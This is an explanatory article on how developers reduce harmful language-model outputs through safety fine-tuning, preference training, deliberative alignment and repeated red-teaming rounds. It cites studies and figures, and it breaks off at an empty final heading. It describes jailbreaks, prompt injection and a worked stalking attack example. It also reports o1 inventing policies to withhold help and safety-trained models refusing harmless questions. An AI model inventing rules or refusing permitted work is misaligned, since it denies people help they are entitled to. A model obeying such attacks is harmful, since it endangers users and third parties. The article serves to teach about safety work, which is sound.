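# Supervised fine-tuning and repeated red teaming as ways to reduce harmful AI outputs

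## What safety fine-tuning and red teaming are

AI developers combine safety fine-tuning and red teaming to make language models produce fewer harmful outputs. In safety fine-tuning, a developer trains a model further on risky requests, each paired with the response the model should give. In red teaming, people or other models try to make the model behave harmfully so that the developer can find its weaknesses. The developer turns those findings into new training examples, retrains the model and tests it again. Developers usually repeat this cycle, called a round, several times.

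### Why a base model continues harmful text

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A model with no other training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. In an example from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 may follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such questions often appear in exam papers. A base model continues a request for help with a crime in the same way. If the most likely continuation is a set of instructions, the model writes them, and nothing in its training marks them as worse than any other text.

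Early measurements support this. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that base models of the time could produce toxic text even from innocuous openings, and that two of the web datasets used to train such models contained a significant amount of offensive material. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a Google language model, had the model complete each of 10,000 sentence openings 25 times and found that the likelihood of a toxic completion closely followed the toxicity of the opening.

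One way to reduce harmful outputs is to filter harmful text out of the pre-training data, but this has drawbacks. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) describes a study in which filtering made a model less likely to write harmful text but also worse at standard benchmarks. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) warns that a chatbot that has never seen abuse might repeat it back to the user, because the chatbots in that study often copied the user's words. A model therefore needs some exposure to hostile input, along with an example of how to respond.

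### What each method changes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a small, curated set of prompts and good responses. This adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until it is likely to produce similar responses. CSET points out that a model trained this way learns to imitate the writers, including their errors, and that the standard method gives developers no way to teach it to avoid especially bad outputs.

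Preference training provides that signal. People, or another model, compare responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. Some developers train the language model directly on these comparisons. Others use reinforcement learning, in which they train a second model to score responses and train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

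Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, a safety example supplies an answer to one request and also shifts what sort of character the Assistant is. That would help explain why training sometimes affects requests that nobody wrote an example for.

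Both kinds of training change the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries the change. Neither reliably deletes knowledge from the model. According to CSET, current fine-tuning techniques leave harmful capabilities in place but keep models from expressing them in most circumstances. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that exploits the remaining circumstances to make it do what its safety training should prevent.

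Red teaming produces a list of a model's failures. If the developer does not act on that list, the model remains as dangerous as before. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call the practice "performative" unless the organisation tracks the problems, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new ones.

A safety classifier is a separate model that reads the request before the chatbot does, or the response before the user does, and can block either. Xu and colleagues note that a developer can improve the classifier without retraining the chatbot. But the classifier needs extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an openly released chatbot can leave the classifier off.

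### The harms at issue

One category of harmful output is instructions that help someone do damage, such as with a weapon or malicious software. According to CSET, early versions of GPT-4 would give advice on buying unlicensed guns and laundering money before OpenAI released the model in 2023. Abuse and hate are a second category, with a longer history. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, observe that AI red teams look for much the same things as social media moderators: hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism and self-harm.

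Bad advice to vulnerable users is harder to spot, because the words themselves may be innocent. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "Yes, you should definitely do it!", which is inoffensive on its own but harmful as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" Privacy leaks occur when a model repeats personal details from its training data or helps someone track a person down. Agents, which are models that can browse, send email or run programs, can also take harmful actions. An agent may delete files it should have kept or follow a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page, file or email to make the agent act against its user.

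Which outputs count as harmful is a matter of judgement. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at first had contractors rate whether an output was "potentially harmful". This required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. Gillespie and colleagues complain that AI companies rarely discuss how they decide what counts as harmful, and that a company's own engineers tend to overlook some harms.

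### How the practice arose

Red teaming began as a military exercise. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. Gillespie and colleagues credit the US military with the term and say the colour refers to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in the Cold War. In both accounts, members of one's own side play the opponent to find weak points. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to attack their own defences.

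In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users goaded it into racist and sexist posts. Chatbot researchers took their method from "Build it, Break it, Fix it", a contest for writing secure programs that security researchers described the same year. The experiments that followed between 2019 and 2022 used systems that developers have since replaced, so their figures are out of date, but the procedure is still in use.

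Dinan and colleagues, at Facebook, applied the contest to a classifier that detects offensive messages. They first trained it on labelled Wikipedia comments. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that they found offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers retrained the classifier on those messages and repeated the process, collecting 1,000 attacks in each of three rounds. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries for each, and their average fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6.

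The team also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. The comparison used F1, a score out of 100 that falls both when a classifier misses offensive messages and when it raises false alarms. On held-out attacks, the classifier trained on the ordinary messages scored 41.8 and the one trained on attacks scored 67.6. The ordinary messages relied on profanity, while the attacks used negation and figures of speech, so training on attacks gave the classifier examples that the ordinary messages lacked. However, the attack-trained classifier's score on the original Wikipedia comments dropped from 83.3 to 78.0. The protection was also weaker when workers could reply within a conversation, where their average score rose again to 2.89 because they could imply something offensive without saying it.

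Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers attack chatbots instead of a classifier. In 5,784 conversations, the crowdworkers tried to get the chatbots to give unsafe replies. The researchers used most of these conversations to train a new classifier and set some aside for testing. They also tried to make the chatbot itself safer. When a classifier flagged a training example, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. Human judges then rated the replies each version of the chatbot gave in 180 of the hostile conversations.

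| Version of the chatbot | What the researchers changed | Acceptable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | Nothing | 55.0% |
| Safe replies trained in | The model | 75.6% |
| Dinan and colleagues' classifier added | Its surroundings | 78.2% |
| Newer classifier added | Its surroundings | 87.2% |
| Classifier trained on the hostile conversations added | Its surroundings | 94.4% |

With 180 conversations, the gap between 75.6% and 78.2% is about five replies and means little. The comparison with 87.2% is more informative because the researchers used that same newer classifier to choose the trained-in replies. The classifier helped more as a filter than as a source of training data. Giving the safe examples much more weight in training also made the chatbot evasive. The share of flagged replies to Reddit threads fell from 7.5% to 0.9%, but the chatbot changed the subject in 66.1% of cases,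 up from 0.2%.

These were chatbots for small talk. Fine-tuning on human demonstrations became the standard way to make a general assistant after Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors took part. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations of good responses, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors next ranked between four and nine responses to each of a further set of prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

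σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the last step, reinforcement learning trained the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version.

Contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method also took little computing compared with pre-training. For the largest model, the supervised step used about 0.13% of the computing used to pre-train GPT-3, and the reinforcement learning used under 2%.

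InstructGPT was weak as a safety measure. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, no fewer when the prompt left that out, and more when the prompt asked for toxicity. This was partly because contractors put helpfulness before harmlessness when the two conflicted in the training data, so the model learned to follow even harmful instructions. Ouyang and colleagues proposed training later versions to refuse some requests. Citing Dinan's work, they also proposed having people search for the model's worst behaviour and adding what they found to the training data.

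That proposal combines the two practices. In 2022 Anthropic had several hundred crowdworkers attack its models, and Microsoft later attacked and retrained its Phi-3 models repeatedly. Red teaming also became a public event after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to get leading models to produce harmful content.

### One request through a round

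Suppose a developer has a chatbot that already declines the most blatant requests. A tester uploads photographs and asks where a former partner now lives, and the chatbot declines. The tester tries again with a sympathetic story that the former partner left medicine behind and may need it. This time the chatbot uses details in the photographs to name a street, and the tester saves the conversation.

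A reviewer labels the response a privacy failure with a risk of stalking, rates it severe, and notes that the chatbot treated a story it could not check as permission. The note matters for fine-tuning because a chatbot trained only on examples with medical excuses might still accept any other excuse.

A writer then composes the response the chatbot should have given. This response declines to locate the person, without accusing the user of anything, and suggests passing the medicine on through a mutual friend or asking the police for a welfare check if there is real danger. The writer adds versions of the example with different excuses and kinds of clue, and also writes helpful answers to harmless requests that look similar, such as a traveller asking where an old holiday photograph was taken.

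The developer mixes these examples with thousands of others and fine-tunes the model on them. For preference training, the developer can pair the street name, as the worse response, with the new response, as the better one. The saved conversation can also help train a safety classifier.

Testers now try the original request again, along with 20 rewordings that were not in the training data. Suppose 14 of the rewordings produced a harmful output from the old model and 3 do so with the new one. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful output as judged by a stated grader, has fallen from 70% to 15%. But the new model also refuses the traveller's request, which it should have answered. This false refusal goes into the next round along with the three rewordings that still work.

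## Writing safety examples and fine-tuning the model on them

People who write the responses a chatbot should have given need a policy that lists the kinds of harm that concern the developer and sets out how the model should respond to each. Without one, two writers may treat the same request in opposite ways, and the model would then train on both answers.

### The written policy

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) is an early example from OpenAI. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories of sensitive topic and wrote a short position on each, with reasons. On health, the model should not diagnose anyone or prescribe treatment, because that could count as practising medicine without a licence. On politics, it should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake. They acknowledge that these positions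 reflect a US outlook and will not suit every culture. But they also point out that "lack of a position is still a position", so a developer cannot avoid the choice by leaving a subject out.

A policy can also sort requests by how an answer could cause harm. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses seven such categories: physical harm and weapons, hazardous substances, hate and harassment, attacks on computer systems, fraud, misuse of private data, and evading detection. OpenAI's categories include privacy and illicit behaviour, and each has its own specification of which responses are safe.

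Dual-use requests are the hardest to write rules for, because the same answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose and the request does not show which the user intends. Somebody who asks how thieves steal cars may want to protect a car or to steal one. A model can refuse, answer in full, or give only the parts that would be of little use to a thief. It can also switch to a safe related task, such as checking how well the user's own car is protected.

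Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Previously, the model was to refuse if a user seemed to want "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The test is now whether the model's response would make a harmful act materially easier to carry out. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for what to do can all count as such help. The model may therefore give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods, but not detailed help with using them. If the user states a wish to cause harm, the model should withhold even the general information that the policy otherwise allows.

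### From refusals to safe completions

The older policy was used with refusal training, which teaches a model to comply fully with some requests and refuse others outright. Yuan and colleagues illustrate its weakness with two prompts to o3, an OpenAI model trained this way. Both were requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it sounded slightly more like a plan. The details were equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had responded to the apparent purpose of the request, which a user can easily hide.

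OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, which it calls safe completions. The fine-tuning examples show the model three ways to respond. It answers harmless requests directly. If the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance without operational detail. If it cannot safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour. For each response, one reward model scores how well it follows the policy (s) and another scores how helpful it is (h), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

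r = h × s.

Suppose a user asks a dual-use question. A full answer that would help a criminal might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. A refusal that directs the user to a legitimate source of help might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. The helpfulness score includes this indirect help, so the model gets a higher reward for offering an alternative when it cannot safely answer. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so training penalises serious violations more than slight ones.

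To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, identical except for their safety training. They collected about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four responses to each, and had a reasoning model grade the responses against OpenAI's policy. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, although it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Its safe responses were also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where the gap was more than one point on a four-point scale. On those prompts it offered safety information and alternatives, while the other version flatly refused.

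The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in design, training data and general ability, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the method than the comparison of the matched pair.

OpenAI was testing its own method with its own grader, so the human ratings are a useful check. Three to five outside reviewers compared responses to each of 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, using their own judgement and without seeing OpenAI's policy.

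| Human reviewers' ratings | Matched pair: refusal training | Matched pair: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The matched models differ only slightly in safety but greatly in helpfulness. The failures also became milder. Reviewers gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer responses from the safe-completion model than from the refusal-trained model. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the reasoning model rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

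General answers are not always safe, however. Uppaal and colleagues wrote 115 sets of prompts, each covering a single task with a harmless version, a malicious version, and a dual-use version with four rewordings. Across 20 models, answers to the dual-use prompts were often unsafe even when they stayed general, because they could still reveal how something works or where its weak points are. Answers that turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with it were unsafe much less often. Requests for an explanation or troubleshooting caused more failures than requests for a plan, even though a plan looks more dangerous.

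In the same study, the average model scored 0.48 out of 1 for safe helpfulness on dual-use prompts, where an unsafe answer counts as zero. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 0.63, but it had also written the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the answers, including its own, so the ranking of individual models may be unreliable. The difference between the two styles of answer is more useful for writing training examples, because it means that a vaguer version of a dangerous answer may still be a bad example. GPT-5's response to the pyrotechnics question is closer to the safer style. It withheld the figures, pointed to professional standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

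### Where the prompts and responses come from

Developers take risky prompts from testers, users and other models. *WildGuard* (2024) describes a dataset that draws on all three, with 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompts with responses. Some prompts make a request directly and others try to disguise it, and both kinds include harmless and harmful examples. The researchers built the dataset to train a safety classifier, but a chatbot needs the same variety. If every disguised request in its training data were harmful, the chatbot could learn to refuse anything with an unusual framing.

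Solaiman and Dennison hired a professional writer to write the responses and provided outlines for the most sensitive questions. One of these questions was "My spouse hit me. How do I cover the scar?" The response in the dataset acknowledges that the person may be unsafe, suggests telling someone they trust, and gives the number of a domestic violence helpline, but does not discuss make-up. A standard refusal would not have addressed the person's safety.

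The choice of writer affected the results. In a first attempt, one of the researchers wrote the examples herself. The fine-tuned model's answers were as weak as her examples and tended to be more biased.

A stronger model can write responses more cheaply than people can. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 2,000 questions from crowdworkers' attacks on Anthropic's models. The existing responses were often too generic to serve as good refusals, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write new ones and checked them by hand. For its Phi-3 models, Microsoft used GPT-4 to replace responses in public datasets and created its own examples for problems its red team had reported (*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, 2024).

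The model in training can also write its own examples. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as CSET explains, a model responds to a red-team prompt, criticises its own response and revises it to be less harmful. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revised responses. Another technique, context distillation, puts safety instructions in the prompt while the model writes, then removes them before training, so that the model learns to respond as though they were still there. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) uses this technique. The researchers ask for responses that follow a set of guidelines, and keep only those that refuse the harmful request and reason in line with the guidelines. They then train the model on the original prompt and the response, without the guidelines.

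All of these methods also need harmless prompts. If every training example containing the word "kill" is a refusal, the model may refuse to explain how to kill weeds. Developers therefore include borderline prompts, which resemble harmful requests but should get a normal answer, such as the traveller's question about where an old holiday photograph was taken. These prompts are as much a part of the safety data as the refusals, because they teach the model when not to refuse.

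### What the fine-tuning loss measures

Once the examples are ready, the developer trains the model to make the written responses more likely. The loss is a number that measures how unlikely the model currently finds a response, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. For a prompt x and a response made up of the tokens y₁, y₂, …, y_T, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

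Here p is the probability that the model gives to the next token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. The formula adds up the natural logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. The total is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this response.

The sum covers only the response tokens, so the model reads the prompt but is not trained to write it. With safety data, training on the prompts would make the model practise writing harmful requests. Some developers still give prompt tokens a small weight. Solaiman and Dennison, for example, weighted them at a tenth of the response tokens.

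Before training, the model might give the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, because it is much more likely to comply with the request. The loss for that token is −log 0.02, or 3.91. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to −log 0.9, or 0.11. The model calculates each token's probability from an internal score, and training pushes the refusal token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.98 at first and 0.1 once the probability reaches 0.9. The push is therefore strongest for the tokens in the example to which the model gives the lowest probability, and it weakens as the model comes to match the example.

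The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.02 to 0.9, the combined probability of all other tokens, including those that would have begun a harmful answer, falls from 0.98 to 0.1. But the example contains only a good response, so it doesn't show the model which alternatives were dangerous. Fine-tuning lowers the probability of the start of a clumsy but harmless reply in the same way as it lowers the probability of the start of instructions for a weapon.

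Preference training shows the model a comparison between better and worse responses, which fine-tuning on examples lacks, so many developers use the same material for both. Microsoft included safety data in both stages for Phi-3, and turned each group of red-team findings into fine-tuning examples or preference pairs, depending on which worked better.

A fine-tuned model's refusals can also depend on how its training examples are phrased. Bianchi and colleagues converted their crowdworkers' questions into commands, so that "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." A model trained on the original questions complied with harmful commands more often than one trained on the commands. Training on half questions and half commands worked about as well as training on commands alone. All three datasets covered the same subject matter, so a dataset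 can include the right harms and still leave out a common way of asking for them.

### How many examples, and in what mixture

Small datasets can change a model's behaviour noticeably. Solaiman and Dennison used only 80 questions and answers, between 40 and 340 words long. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and science, and they added the other ten after a first evaluation showed where the model was weak. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and tested them on 40 new questions, most of which had no close match in the training data.

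Human raters found that the fine-tuned models followed the written positions better than the originals in every category, and the largest models improved most. Fine-tuning on a comparison set of 100 passages from books and Wikipedia reduced toxicity less, so good writing alone does not explain the result. On most standard benchmarks, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its accuracy before fine-tuning.

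The 80 examples were enough for a limited purpose. The researchers chose that number after trials in which the model's punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. These measure style and basic competence. The 40 test questions covered sensitive topics but were not attempts to trick the model. Some old associations also survived fine-tuning. For example, smaller fine-tuned models still mentioned terrorism when they completed a sentence about Muslims.

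Bianchi and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 general instructions and added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Without any safety examples, a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, about 2% to 5% of the training mixture, reduced it substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, even with 2,000 safety examples.

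The safety training also made the model overcautious. The researchers tested it on 50 harmless questions from an early version of XSTest, a set of prompts that look dangerous but are not. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with needless caution, such as refusing to answer. Most of its safety examples were refusals, and the researchers had not added borderline examples to show when a refusal was wrong. The benchmarks missed the problem because they test knowledge and reasoning and contain no questions that sound dangerous. The researchers did not test jailbreaks, so their figure of 500 to 1,000 examples applies only to open requests for harmful content.

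*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report from Meta, describes a mixture that addresses both gaps by combining adversarial prompts, which try to get around the model's safety training, with borderline prompts that the model should answer. Meta tracked both how often the model broke the safety policy and how often it wrongly refused, since a gain on one measure can hide a loss on the other. The writers also followed guidelines on the tone of refusals. The model with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than the one with 70 billion to reach similar safety, because the larger model was better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. This fits the finding that Solaiman and Dennison's examples had the most effect on the largest models. A mixture that suits one model may therefore be wrong for a smaller version of it.

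Microsoft's figures suggest that a model can refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. In tests with XSTest, the smaller Llama 3 model refused 81.5% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%. Another Phi-3 model refused 96.5% of harmful prompts, but also 26.4% of harmless ones. Meta and Microsoft's training differed in many ways, so borderline data may not explain the whole gap in false refusals.

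Safety examples usually make up a small part of a much larger dataset, and the rest of that dataset can interfere with them. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, many of the refusals that GPT-3.5 wrote began with stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Similar phrases occur throughout general training data that comes from chatbots, often in reply to harmless requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) removed the general examples that contained such phrases, leaving about 300,000 to combine with its safety data. Without this filtering, the model would have learned from contradictory refusals. For Phi-3, Microsoft tried several mixtures and compared the resulting models on safety and general quality before passing any to its red team.

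The effect of these choices is easier to see in openly published models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on models from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a test with 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones, all worded like jailbreaks. One model refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts and would look nearly perfect in a test that contained only those, but it answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Another answered every harmless prompt but refused only 12.6% of the harmful ones. A third did reasonably well on both, refusing 71.7% of the harmful prompts and answering 92.3% of the harmless ones.

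### Training on reasoning about the policy

All these datasets give the model the results of the policy but not the policy itself, so it has to infer the rule from examples. A refusal to help find a former partner and a helpful answer about a holiday photograph are consistent with several rules, and the model may learn the wrong one. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its reasoning models in 2024, tries to teach the rule as well. Reasoning models write out a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the method trains them to apply the policy in those steps.

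OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. The developer trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, the developer adds the relevant section of the policy to the model's instructions. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
3. Another model, which also has access to the policy, scores these outputs, and the developer discards the poor ones.
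4. The developer removes the policy text and fine-tunes the model on the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.
5. Reinforcement learning improves the reasoning further, using a reward model that can consult the policy.

This is context distillation again, with the reasoning included in the response. The loss is the same, but it also covers the tokens in which the model recalls and applies a rule. Nobody has to write the answers by hand, so a developer can produce new training data whenever the policy changes. In earlier methods such as Constitutional AI, the developer used written principles to judge or revise responses, but the model did not learn the text of those principles.

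In OpenAI's example, a user encodes a request for help avoiding the police and adds instructions meant to stop the model from refusing. The model decodes the request in its chain of thought, identifies the trick, finds the policy on helping with wrongdoing and declines. A model that answers immediately can't work through these steps first.

OpenAI (2024) used an automated grader to compare o1, its first full model with this training, to GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a chain of thought. It published the figures in o1's system card, a developer's report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards.

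| Test | What the figures show | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | Responses that were not unsafe | 99% | 100% |
| Harder harmful requests | Responses that were not unsafe | 71.3% | 92% |
| Toxic conversations with real users | Responses that were not unsafe | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless prompts from XSTest | Prompts answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Harmful requests with images | Responses that were not unsafe | 99% | 96% |
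| Harmless requests with images | Prompts answered | 48% | 96% |

The largest gains came on the harder requests and on harmless requests with images, about half of which GPT-4o had refused. But o1 gave unsafe responses to harmful requests with images somewhat more often than GPT-4o did. o1 was also more capable and trained differently overall, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment.

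A model that reasons about rules can also make up rules. OpenAI used a monitoring model to look for deception in about 100,000 responses from its o1 models. In 91 of them, the model had made up a policy and then withheld information because of it. In one conversation, the model refused to write a study plan for a user's university application because it reasoned that this would amount to academic cheating, although OpenAI had no such rule.

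Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic approach on open models with much less data. *STAR-1* (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on just 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, reached an average safety rate of 96.1% across five benchmarks, 8.1 points above a standard version of the same model that had already been through extensive safety training. Reasoning scores generally fell by between 1.1% and 3.0%, though the largest model's rose slightly. The examples may not need elaborate reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment on models that handle images, in which simple reasoning achieved comparable safety.

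The source of the reasoning matters more. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models as teachers to write training examples for six smaller or less capable student models. Larger teachers gave safer responses themselves, but their students were not consistently safer. Weak teachers clearly damaged their students' general ability. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general benchmarks after training on examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

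The students also kept some of their old behaviour. When Pathmanathan and Huang generated eight responses to the same harmful prompt, a student that had failed on a single attempt often gave a safe response more than half the time. The unsafe responses tended to resemble, in the model's internal calculations, what the student would have produced before the training, so the researchers tried choosing the response that was least like the student's earlier behaviour. This reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. They measured success with a safety classifier that they had also used to filter the training data. Choosing responses this way also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge. The problem remained after later reinforcement learning, and choosing among responses still helped.

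*STAR-1* and OpenAI both measure how well a model follows a written policy. *On Deliberative Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports the method for that purpose but warns against relying on it more widely. A model that applies a policy carefully will also apply the policy's mistakes and omissions. The training also uses a model's own judgement to select its examples, so an early error could grow as training continues. The essay adds that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were designed for models that do not reason about a policy, and that attackers will probably develop new ones for models that do.

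## Running a round of red teaming

Developers can write safety examples only for failures they know about, so they need testers to find the others. Before testing starts, someone has to choose the testers, what they will look for and which version of the model they will attack. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) explains how OpenAI has made these choices since 2022, when it first brought in outside testers for an image generator. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) draws on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's own red team.

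### Deciding what to test

A threat model sets out who might cause harm with a system, how they might do it and who would suffer. For each area of testing, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For the chatbot that worked out a street name from photographs, the risk is stalking, the victim is the former partner, and the threat is a user with pictures and a plausible story.

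OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know what the new model is likely to be good at. Outside testers then refine or add to them. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI was more concerned about misleading pictures and biased portrayals of people.

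Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the damage a system could do in the real world and working backwards to the ways of causing it. A team that starts with an attack technique may get it to work without learning about any likely harm. The system's abilities narrow the search, because a small model may know too little about weapons to need testing on them. How the system is used also matters, since the same model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps somebody write fiction.

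A threat model can feature an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident instead of an attacker. Microsoft's testers play such users too, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think an accidental failure is probably worse than the same failure under attack. In one operation, testers talked to a chatbot as people in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who mentioned self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand, because a single picture of a male boss isn't evidence of bias.

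Some weaknesses lie outside the model. Microsoft's team found that a video-processing product relied on an outdated software component, which an attacker could have used to reach internal systems. Fine-tuning the model would not have helped. The product's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network.

### Choosing testers and what they can use

Crowdworkers are relatively easy to recruit in large numbers, but they usually have little time. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six red-teaming exercises, five of them run by AI companies. Crowdworkers typically spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. With so little time, crowdworkers kept returning to subjects where harmful outputs were easy to produce, which could leave harder subjects untested.

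Domain experts can test models on those harder subjects and judge the responses. OpenAI had scientists assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. At Microsoft, language models grade simple cases such as hate speech well enough, but the red team has had to ask experts to assess some responses on specialised subjects. Experts become more important as models improve, because fewer people know enough to tell whether an advanced answer is dangerous.

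Testers who speak other languages can check whether safety training works outside English. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English after training them for safety only in English. Refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. But these languages all have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for languages with less. Translating English test prompts isn't enough, because what counts as harmful varies with politics and culture.

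Outside testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, while employees can begin earlier and work on material the company cannot share. Many outside testers also have research or business interests of their own, and early access to a model may give them an unfair advantage over competitors.

Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions of a model that testers might receive.

| Version | Main use | Main drawback |
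|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Shows early what the model is capable of | Harder to use, and unlike the finished product |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Tests the model's own refusals | Safety still differs from the finished product |
| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | Tests filters and other outside protections | May lack live monitoring and enforcement against abusive users |
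| After release | Tests everything that users encounter | Users may have met the failures already |

Testing a model without safeguards shows how much harm it could do if its protections failed, while testing it with safeguards shows how easily they fail. A developer that wants to know both has to test more than one version. Findings from an early version may be out of date by release.

The interface affects the findings too. Testers with API access can send many prompts automatically, while those using the ordinary chat window see what users will see. OpenAI has also built platforms that display several responses side by side, which makes it easier to notice when a model fails only some of the time.

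### Instructions, records and findings

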